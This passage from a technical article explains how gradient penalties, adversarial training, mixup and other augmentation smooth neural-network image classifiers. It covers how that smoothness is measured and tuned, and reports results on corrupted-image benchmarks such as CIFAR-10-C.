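where ε is now the radius of the allowed region. Let g be the input gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g · δ, and the best choice of δ depends on how one measures its size. If its Euclidean length may not exceed ε, the best δ points along g and raises the loss by ε times the length of g. If each coordinate may change by up to ε, the best δ moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of g, and the rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. With g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the two perturbations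 are (0.06, −0.08) and (0.1, −0.1), and the rises are 0.5 and 0.7. In general,

worst-case loss ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗,

where the dual norm ‖g‖∗ is the largest value of g · δ over all δ of size 1.

This penalises the size of the gradient, whereas double backpropagation penalises its square. Replacing the fixed radius with a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2c) on the perturbation gives the square, because the best δ is then cg and the increase in loss minus the penalty is c‖g‖²/2. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) generalises this to other penalties on the perturbation, each of which corresponds to a different gradient penalty.

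Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained the same small network using either gradient penalties or adversarial examples, each at many strengths, and the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. Finlay and Oberman tested changes of about 3% and found that adversarial training produced clearly more robust networks than their gradient penalty.

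At larger radii, the first-order estimate can fall below the true worst-case loss, partly because a real perturbation can expose false confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the worst case for a linear classifier can be computed exactly by subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin. With weights (3, 4), a margin of 2 and a limit of 0.4 per coordinate, the margin falls to −0.8 and the logistic loss is 1.17, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.46. If the weights and margin are five times larger, the first-order estimate drops to 0.0007, but the true worst-case loss rises to 4.02. A loss-gradient penalty therefore favours this rescaling, although adversarial training penalises it.

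For deep networks there is no exact formula, so Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent. For one training example, the loop is:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed region around x.
2. Compute the input gradient and move each coordinate a small step in the direction of its sign.
3. Move any coordinate that has left the allowed region back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
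5. Update the weights on the resulting input with the original label, treating the perturbation as constant.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. This suggests that the search comes close to the worst case, though it cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a single large step from a random starting point can be enough for training. They took six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. But during one-step training, the network sometimes abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting one-step ones. They call this catastrophic overfitting, and testing against a multi-step attack during training reveals it.

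Training with random noise gives little protection against worst-case perturbations, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel instead of adding up as worst-case changes do. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers by changing each pixel by 0.25. Error under attack was 89.4% without a defence, 86.2% after training with random changes of ±0.25, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

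Adversarial training does not constrain the model outside the allowed perturbation radius. Slightly rotating an image or noticeably brightening it can move it well beyond that radius. Even within the radius, smoothness at the training inputs may not carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss gradients shrank on training images during training but grew on test images.

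### Mixing two examples

Both methods so far keep the original label. Mixup, introduced by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two training examples and also blends their labels:

x̃ = t xᵢ + (1 − t) xⱼ and ỹ = t yᵢ + (1 − t) yⱼ.

The weight t comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends take at least 90% from one image.

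Mixup blends labels along with inputs, so it trains the model to change its output gradually between classes. In the dataset with points at 0 and 1, a blend at position x has label x. The straight line therefore has zero squared error on all blends, while the steep sigmoid has an error of about 0.07. Noise with σ = 0.1 favours the sigmoid instead. Zhang and colleagues measured smaller input gradients between CIFAR-10 training images after mixup. Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's clean test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

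*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to shrinking all inputs and labels towards their averages, then adding related random perturbations to both. With α = 1, the shrinking factor is 0.75, so with ten equally common classes the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.775 and the others rise from 0 to 0.025, which discourages overconfidence. To second order, the random perturbations act partly as a Jacobian penalty that is strongest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. Because the network learned from shrunken inputs, Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking test inputs in the same way, and found that this improved accuracy and calibration.

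### Choosing which directions should not matter

A Lipschitz limit treats all directions alike. Consider an input with two coordinates, where the first is −0.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other, and the second is unrelated to the class but may shift by 10 in a new domain. A linear score with a slope limit of 1 can have weights (0.6, 0.8), in which case the shift changes the score by 8, but switching class changes it by only 0.6. Scaling the weights to meet a limit of 0.01 shrinks both effects a hundredfold and leaves their ratio the same. Adding noise with σ = 10 to the second coordinate instead adds 100w₂² to the expected squared error, where w₂ is that coordinate's weight. This pushes w₂ towards zero during training without penalising the weight on the first coordinate.

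Rotations, crops, and changes of colour or style do this for images, where the irrelevant direction is rarely a single coordinate. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applies random artistic styles to photographs. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argue that augmentation uses knowledge of the domain, while weight decay and dropout restrict a network without it. Across several image classifiers, they found that light augmentation alone improved clean accuracy by an average of 8.5% over the baseline, compared with 3.0% for weight decay and dropout together. They did not test Lipschitz constraints.

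Chaining many transformations gives more variety, but the result may no longer resemble the original image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) limits this by blending. It applies three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotation or posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels), to the same image. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the original. Unlike mixup, it uses only one training image at a time, so the label stays the same.

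AugMix makes two such versions of each image and adds a consistency term to the loss:

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂).

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's predicted probabilities for the original image and the two versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of the three predictions from their mean. Suppose the network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.19. With the usual weight, λ = 12, the consistency term adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.11 for the label loss on the original. In an ablation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the consistency term lowered the error from 13.1% to 11.2%.

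A consistency term also avoids the residual problem in Bishop's expansion. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the squared difference between the clean and noisy outputs averages 4σ² + 3σ⁴ whatever the target is, so curvature can no longer lower the loss by moving the noisy output towards the target. *Tied-Augment* (Kurtulus, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a network's internal features and shows that, for small Gaussian noise, the term is purely a squared-Jacobian penalty. With stronger image augmentation, the method raised a large network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.3% to 85.0%.

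Consistent predictions can still be wrong. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 on all three images, the consistency term is zero, and only the label loss pushes the prediction towards the right answer.

### When a transformation changes the correct label

Augmentation can change an image's correct label. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and Hendrycks and colleagues show that recolouring a bird can make it look like another species. Training on the altered image with the original label then teaches the network a mistake. A consistency term doesn't need a label for the altered image, but it still pushes the predictions for the original and altered images together when they should differ.

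Whether a perturbation of a given length preserves the label depends on its direction. Suppose two images from different classes are 10 apart. With an adversarial radius of 5.5, the midpoint is within reach of both images, so the model is trained to give it two different labels. Gaussian noise of the same length hardly moves either image towards the other, so the labels remain valid.

Cropping can cause the same conflict. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied ImageNet training with crops that keep as little as 8% of the image. A crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". The remedy is to crop the car pictures less and leave the cropping of wheel pictures unchanged. Adjusting the crops by class raised accuracy on the affected classes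 by 2.5%.

Some of the apparent damage comes from ambiguous labels. On the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points under the original labels, but by only 1 point when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any of several plausible labels. Average accuracy can also hide harm to individual classes. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) found on smaller datasets that average accuracy at first rose with crop strength, and fell only after accuracy on some classes had dropped sharply.

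Mixup can also produce wrong labels. *GenLabel* (2022) gives an example with three points on a line, where −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 to another. Blending −1 and 1 equally gives 0, but with the wrong label. Leaving out such blends improved accuracy on several real datasets. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours blends of examples that are close together.

How often this happens seems to depend on the data. On CIFAR-100, *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) found that blends produced by five methods lay about equally far from all other classes, probably in empty space between them. For text, *inversedMixup* (2026) converted blended representations back into sentences, checked them by hand, and found that wrong labels were common at every mixing ratio. Having a language model relabel the sentences improved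 results.

### Practical choices

The perturbation should match the expected change in the inputs. If the camera's angle or colour balance will vary, rotations and colour changes are suitable. If someone may choose inputs to cause errors, random noise is not enough and adversarial training is the natural choice. When the change is unknown, a varied mixture such as AugMix is a reasonable default, though how much any augmentation helps in a new domain depends on how closely it resembles the real change. For text, one adds noise to the numerical representations of the words, since the words themselves cannot change by a small amount.

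The perturbation should be as large as the labels allow, which is easiest to check by looking at altered examples. Varying its size also helps. Noise with a fixed σ moves every CIFAR image by nearly the same distance, so training on that noise alone leaves out clean and mildly noisy images, and the network can overfit to one noise level. For mixup on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 useful, while large values led to underfitting.

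Including clean examples in training protects accuracy on clean data but weakens the regularisation. If half of each batch is clean and half adversarial, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, the first-order penalty has weight ε/2 instead of ε. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) shows that, for linear regression with new noise in every epoch, K noisy copies alongside each clean example give K/(K + 1) of the full penalty. For example, one copy gives half the penalty and nine give 90%. In Hagiwara's experiments, fixed noisy copies had a very similar effect when the model had fewer parameters than examples, but a model with more parameters than examples overfitted to the fixed noise. A separate weight on the augmented loss controls the balance more directly. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*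 (2025) describes this approach, with contrast changes as the augmentation.

A label loss on the altered copies is enough when the transformation is certain to preserve the label. A consistency term requires extra forward passes, three per image in AugMix instead of one, but it directly penalises changes in the output. Like a Jacobian penalty, it can also use unlabelled images, as long as the batch also includes labelled examples from which the network can learn the correct answers.

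## Measuring smoothness and choosing its strength

Gradient penalties, Lipschitz constraints and augmentation all have a strength setting, such as the penalty weight λ, the limit L or the size of the perturbation. The setting alone doesn't determine how smooth the trained network is. The same λ can affect two networks very differently, so one has to measure the slope after training.

### Bracketing the slope

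*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that with three layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. This is because it is already hard to tell whether the constant is zero, and an estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor would settle that question, since any multiple of zero is zero.

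In practice, one computes upper and lower bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound, though it is often far too high. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian across many inputs is a lower bound, because the network is that steep at one of those inputs.

A pair search also gives a lower estimate. It looks for the two inputs with the largest ratio

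‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

This ratio cannot exceed the steepest slope on the segment between the two inputs, and is usually smaller. For the earlier wavy function, the inputs 0 and 0.5 give a ratio of 5, while the slope halfway between them is 7.3. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh found that searching over pairs of inputs gave worse estimates than sampled Jacobians. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

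Khromov and Singh checked the range on a problem small enough to search thoroughly, a classifier trained on three overlapping classes of points in a plane. The lower estimate, the largest Jacobian norm at the training points, was 135.8, and the upper estimate, the product of spectral norms, was 389.1. Sampling a million points across the plane gave 144.2, about 6% above the lower estimate. The function was steepest at the boundaries between classes, and because the classes overlapped, some training points lay close to those boundaries. With well-separated classes the lower estimate can be much worse, as in the earlier example of a steep step between two flat data points.

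For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is the better guide. They tested this on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, by taking the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms and measuring the norm at a million blends of them. The norms increased by less than a factor of two.

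Even the lower estimate takes a lot of computation. Each Jacobian for an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh estimate that calculating one for every training image would take almost as much compute as training the network, so they used a random subset. Power iteration on the Jacobian is an alternative that avoids computing the full matrix, because it needs only products of the Jacobian and its transpose with vectors.

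### Which inputs to measure

A gradient penalty flattens the function at the points sampled during training, so measuring the slope at those points makes the network look smoother than it is elsewhere. Measuring it on held-out data from the same source is a fairer test.

Paths between inputs can reveal steep regions that both ends miss. The change in output from x to x′ is

f(x′) − f(x) = average over t from 0 to 1 of J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x),

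so if the output changes a lot while the slope is small at both ends, the function must be steep somewhere in between. Measuring the Jacobian at several values of t shows where.

The shifted inputs matter most. If each damaged image has a clean original, the ratio used in the pair search measures how strongly the network reacts to that damage. This is often more informative than the steepest slope, which may lie in a direction in which the damage never moves the image. Images from another hospital have no such originals, but one can still compare their Jacobian norms with those of held-out images from the first hospital, without needing labels. Larger norms at the new hospital would mean that the smoothness achieved in training doesn't extend to it, though small norms would not show that the predictions there are correct.

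Khromov and Singh found that adding adversarially perturbed images or out-of-distribution inputs raised their lower estimates only slightly. This is encouraging, but they mainly studied networks trained without explicit smoothness regularisation, so the result gives little evidence about a network in which a penalty has reduced the slope only near the training data.

### Local and global smoothing on two moons

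Rosca and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with spectral normalisation on two moons, a dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained small four-layer networks and estimated the local Lipschitz constant in neighbourhoods across the whole plane, with an exhaustive grid search in each.

The gradient penalty smoothed the function mainly around the data and let the layers have different spectral norms. Spectral normalisation set every layer's norm to 1 and smoothed the function over much of the plane, including where there was no data. With the norms set to 1, the network fitted the two crescents badly.

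Raising the limit to 10 gave a much better fit, and so did rescaling the data while keeping the limit at 1. The two changes have the same effect, because if a function h(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, h(10x) can have a slope of up to 10 with respect to x. The poor fit therefore came from a limit that was too low for the scale of the data, and it doesn't show that spectral normalisation is unsuitable for the task.

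### A limit in the wrong units

The same problem arises with images, because software usually rescales pixel values before they reach the network. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the software divides them by a standard deviation of 0.25. All distances become four times larger, so a slope limit of 1 with respect to the rescaled inputs allows a slope of 4 with respect to the original pixels. The squared gradient with respect to the rescaled inputs is 16 times smaller, so a gradient penalty with the same λ is 16 times weaker.

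The strictness of a slope limit also depends on image resolution. Doubling the width and height of images by repeating each pixel doubles the Euclidean distance between any two of them. A classifier that gives the same outputs as before then has half the slope, so the same limit is easier to meet.

If a limit is too tight, accuracy is poor even on the training data and improves when the limit is loosened. A network whose limit is too loose has the same accuracy and slopes as an unregularised one. Converting all slopes, limits and perturbation sizes to the original pixel units before comparing them avoids confusion.

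### An interaction with the optimiser

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects smoothness. Rosca and colleagues trained two MNIST classifiers without any smoothness regularisation, using different learning rates. The classifiers reached the same test accuracy but differed in smoothness throughout training. Smoothness was measured by the product of the layers' spectral norms (Rosca, 2023, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*). This product doesn't always change in proportion to the network's actual slope. In a very wide network that Khromov and Singh trained, it grew 10-fold during training while the largest sampled Jacobian norm grew 40-fold.

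Constraints can change how well an optimiser works. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix W by its spectral norm, which also divides the gradient with respect to W by that norm. If the norm is 5, a plain gradient step on W is five times smaller than at a norm of 1. W is then divided by 5, so the resulting change in the normalised matrix is five times smaller again, and the effective learning rate is 25 times lower.

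Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also matters. Rosca and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to an image generator's discriminator, the network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended less on the learning rate when momentum was low, but training was slower and more sensitive to its settings when momentum was high.

An improvement after adding a constraint may have nothing to do with smoothness. Rosca found that spectral normalisation improved agents that learned to play Atari games, provided that only some layers used it. She then got the same improvement without constraining the network, by changing the optimiser to imitate the effect of spectral normalisation on training.

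One sign of this problem is that the ranking of methods changes with the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate and momentum separately for each method and each regularisation strength, including the unregularised network, fixes this.

### A low average with a steep tail

An average can hide a small number of very steep points. Martnishn and Anderson measured the whole distribution of input-gradient lengths on MNIST, using three random seeds per setting. Their largest ReLU networks gave these results:

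| Method | Accuracy | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.0% | 0.10 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 97.9% | 0.11 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Layer-wise penalty | 97.2% | 0.08 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 95.9% | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The layer-wise penalty and spectral normalisation had the same mean, but their 99th percentiles differed by a factor of 2.5. Without regularisation, the largest network had a lower mean than the smallest (0.10 compared with 0.17) but a higher 99th percentile (3.6 compared with 3.0), so the larger network would look smoother if only the mean were measured.

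Martnishn and Anderson write that the 99th percentile under an input-gradient penalty can be nearly four times higher than under their layer-wise penalty, but in their results the ratio is 1.8 to 2.5 for ReLU networks and 2.3 to 3.0 for networks with polynomial activations. Even these ratios are limited evidence about input-gradient penalties in general, because the one they tested was probably too weak.

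The 99th percentile can also mislead. In one polynomial network, the layer-wise penalty lowered it from about 3.9 to 1.7, but the maximum rose from 12.5 to 19.7. The mean, several high percentiles and the maximum are therefore all worth reporting, and the steepest examples are worth looking at individually.

The gradient of the loss nearly vanishes when a prediction is confident and correct, so some of the largest gradients reflect mistakes. If a network misclassifies 2% of images, the 1% with the largest gradients may all be errors. Measuring the output gradient, or separating correct from incorrect predictions, helps to distinguish a steep function from an inaccurate one.

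### A target that training does not reach

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested a penalty that has a target Lipschitz constant but doesn't enforce it. Their classifier maps each image to a short vector, called an embedding, and picks the class whose example image has the nearest embedding. For each training image x, they draw a noisy copy y and add the penalty

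λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² ‖x − y‖²),

where φ is the network that computes the embedding. If φ really had Lipschitz constant L, an embedding that could move by a distance r without changing class would give the image a certified radius of r/L.

With a target of L = 0.032 and λ = 10, 25% of sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10 still violated the limit after training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of output change to input change between an image and its noisy copy averaged 0.081. The true Lipschitz constant must be at least that large, so a robustness radius calculated from the target would be at least 2.5 times too large. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness as empirical rather than certified.

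A low violation rate would not have proved that the network met the limit either, because random noise rarely points in the steepest direction. Suppose a network stretches one of CIFAR's 3,072 input directions by a factor of 1 and ignores the others. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it typically stretches random noise by only 1/√3072, or about 0.018. It would violate a limit of 0.032 on only about 8% of noisy pairs.

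Raising λ reduced the violations, but the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| λ | MNIST: violations / accuracy | CIFAR-10: violations / accuracy | Imagenette: violations / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% / 98.5% | 100% / 78.1% | 98% / 76.4% |
| 10 | 25% / 98.3% | 95% / 75.5% | 55% / 66.5% |
| 100 | 4% / 98.1% | 40% / 67.0% | 13% / 30.7% |

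The effect of λ also depends on L and the noise level σ. With L at 0.7 or above, the penalty nearly vanished because ordinary training already kept the stretch below that level. Lowering L from 0.032 to 0 made almost no difference. A larger σ made the limit easier to meet, because the allowed change in the embedding grows in proportion to the distance between x and y, while the actual change levels off. A low violation rate can therefore occur simply because the noisy copies were far away. Khan and colleagues recommend tuning the three settings together and reporting all of them.

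### A tuning procedure

An unregularised network of the same size provides a baseline for accuracy and slopes on held-out and shifted inputs. The size matters because width alone changes the slope. In experiments by Khromov and Singh, the slope rose with width until the network could just fit the training data, then fell as width increased further.

The next step is to sweep the strength over several powers of ten, from a value with no visible effect to one that clearly lowers training accuracy. Testing a single strength gives little information about a method, as the two moons experiment shows. For methods with several settings, such as L, λ and σ, a random search over combinations is better than tuning each one alone.

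Methods should be compared at equal clean accuracy. In the MNIST results above, spectral normalisation gave the lowest slopes but also lost two percentage points of accuracy. It would be fairer to loosen its limit until its accuracy matched the layer-wise penalty's 97.2%, and then compare the slopes. Each slope should also be divided by the network's typical margin to cancel out any rescaling of the scores.

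The final strength should be chosen on shifted data that is separate from the final test. For example, one could choose it on noise and blur and test on fog and snow, or choose it on images from one new hospital and test on images from another. Khan and colleagues chose their settings on held-out training data, which is reasonable for their purpose but cannot show which strength works best under a shift. Choosing on the test shift inflates the measured accuracy. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If 30 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.6 points better than it is. The real inflation is usually smaller because settings tested on the same images partly share their errors.

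The next step is to retrain the chosen setting and the baseline with several new random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference in mean accuracy between two methods with three seeds each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an apparent gain of 1 point is weak evidence of a real improvement. Accuracy under shift can vary more between seeds than clean accuracy does, so it may need more runs.

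A final check is whether the loss is steep near data points where its gradient is small. One can compare the rise in loss that the input gradient predicts for a given perturbation size with the largest rise that a multi-step attack of that size finds from several random starting points. If the attack finds a much larger rise, the gradient at the data point is a poor guide to the loss around it, as in the extreme case of a steep step between two flat data points.

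The attack has to target the classification loss alone. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly let the attack maximise the smoothness penalty as well, which made their network appear much more robust than it was. A weak attack can also overstate robustness. Khan and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of 49 published defences in which robustness under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one, with drops of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, they used an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Against the prototype classifier, these perturbations had an average length of 0.194 both with and without the smoothness penalty.

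## Accuracy on corrupted images

The standard tests of accuracy on corrupted images are CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32 × 32 images, and ImageNet-C, which uses larger photographs. Each applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to ordinary test images, at five levels of severity. Three are noise, four are blur, four are weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The usual score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations. The tests are meant to measure how a network copes with unfamiliar corruptions, so training on any of the 15 gives it an unfair advantage.

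### The same network, trained in different ways

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared three of the methods from earlier sections on one network, a ResNet-18. They trained it with a gradient penalty on the loss, with Gaussian noise, or with adversarial training, and swept the strength of each method separately. Their results for individual corruptions on CIFAR-10-C give the following averages, in per cent:

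| Training | Clean images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 | The 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 52.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 69.6 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
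| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 0.1 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 |

Adversarial training raised the average from 74.6% to 83.4%, at a cost of 1.5 percentage points on clean images. The gradient penalty gained less than half as much. (Another table in the paper puts its average at 78.8% instead of 78.3%.)

Noise training has an unfair advantage because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and resembles two others. The last column leaves out all three. Without them, the gradient penalty gained only 0.4 points and training with noise on every image lost 0.7, while adversarial training and training with noise on half the images both gained nearly 4. About two thirds of adversarial training's gain in the full average came from the three noise corruptions.

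Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on the weather category in Kireev and colleagues' results, although they write that it improved every category. Accuracy rose on snow and frost but dropped from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog. Every method in the table lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

The gradient penalty's weak result is surprising, because training on small perturbations is nearly equivalent to penalising gradients. Kireev and colleagues conclude that this equivalence cannot explain the gains from noise and adversarial training. They did not test why, but one possible reason is that a loss-gradient penalty nearly vanishes on confident predictions, even where the output changes steeply with the input.

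The main result seems reliable for CIFAR-10. A larger network improved by a similar amount, from 75.6% to 85.5%. Kireev and colleagues chose the strengths on the test corruptions, but choosing the Euclidean radius on four other corruptions gave the same value. Adversarial training also reduced overconfidence on corrupted images, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

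On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. A poorly chosen perturbation radius is unlikely to explain the small gain, since Kireev and colleagues widened the range of radii they tested until the best one lay inside it. Adding noise to half the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. They report no result for a gradient penalty on this dataset.

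### Why a small radius works best

The radius of 0.1 is much smaller than those common in work on adversarial robustness. The effect of the radius on CIFAR-10-C accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Euclidean radius | All 15 | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
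| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The pattern was the same when the attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. A limit of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy, while the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below standard training.

This explains much of an earlier disagreement over whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) tested published adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. One ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for its standard counterpart. On fog, it scored 5.8%, compared with 45.8%. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons did not adjust the radius. The objection is well supported on CIFAR-10, but their gain on ImageNet-100 was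 so small that adversarial training still looks like a poor choice there.

It may seem odd that a radius of 0.1 helps against corruptions that move a CIFAR image 20 to 100 times as far. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this for Gaussian noise. Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The nearest misclassified point is then at distance

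d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, d is only 0.23, although the noise moves a CIFAR image by about 5.5. If training pushes the boundary away by another 0.1, to 0.33, the error rate under the same noise falls from 1% to about 0.04%. Ford and colleagues found that deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly follow the same relation.

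The argument relies on the noise being random, so that very little of its length points towards the boundary. Fog, however, changes large areas of an image uniformly. If that change points towards the boundary, an extra margin of 0.1 makes little difference.

### Overfitting to one noise level

In the first table, adding noise to half the images worked much better than adding it to all of them. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to one noise level. When every image was noisy, the best σ was 0.05, which moves each image a Euclidean distance of about 2.8. Training then lowers the loss at that distance from the original image, but not necessarily at smaller distances.

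The network trained only on noisy images was tested on CIFAR-10 images at many noise levels. Its loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both cleaner and noisier images. Leaving half of each training batch clean largely removed this problem and allowed stronger noise (σ = 0.1). Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%.

The effect was stronger on ImageNet-100. With noise on every image, the best σ was 0.001, the smallest value tested, and even that gave 46.7% accuracy, below standard training. Leaving half the images clean didn't remove the problem completely. The loss still peaked at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

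Adversarial training didn't have this problem because it searches the whole region within the radius, including small perturbations, whereas fixed noise samples little more than the surface of a sphere. Mixing in clean images therefore didn't help adversarial training.

### Does noise training help with other corruptions?

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found almost no transfer from one kind of noise to another. They trained networks from scratch on a 16-class version of ImageNet. A single network could learn to handle eight distortions well, but its accuracy on a type of noise left out of training was 11 to 14%, not far above the 6% expected by chance.

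Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, also found little benefit beyond the noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues then reported that noise training, if properly tuned, also improves accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions. They fine-tuned a network already trained on clean images, kept half of each batch clean, and optimised σ.

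The disagreement is clearer in the ImageNet-C results that exclude noise corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with noise on every image, and the table includes this model.

| Experiment | Network | Noise during training | Change without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontijo Lopes and colleagues | ResNet-50 | every image, σ up to 0.1 | about 1% fewer errors |
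| Yin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | every image, σ up to 0.4 | +0.3 points |
| Ford and colleagues | Inception v3 | every image, σ up to 0.4 | +4.0 points |
| Rusak and colleagues | Inception v3 | half the images, σ = 0.4 | +4.9 points |
| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-50 | half the images, σ = 0.5 | +4.8 points |

Rusak and colleagues describe the effect that Ford and colleagues found as very weak. But on the same type of network, Rusak's gain was less than one point larger than Ford's when noise corruptions were excluded. Most of Rusak's advantage was on noise. On the ResNet-50, the difference between training procedures was much larger, although Yin and colleagues tested only 12 of the 15 corruptions.

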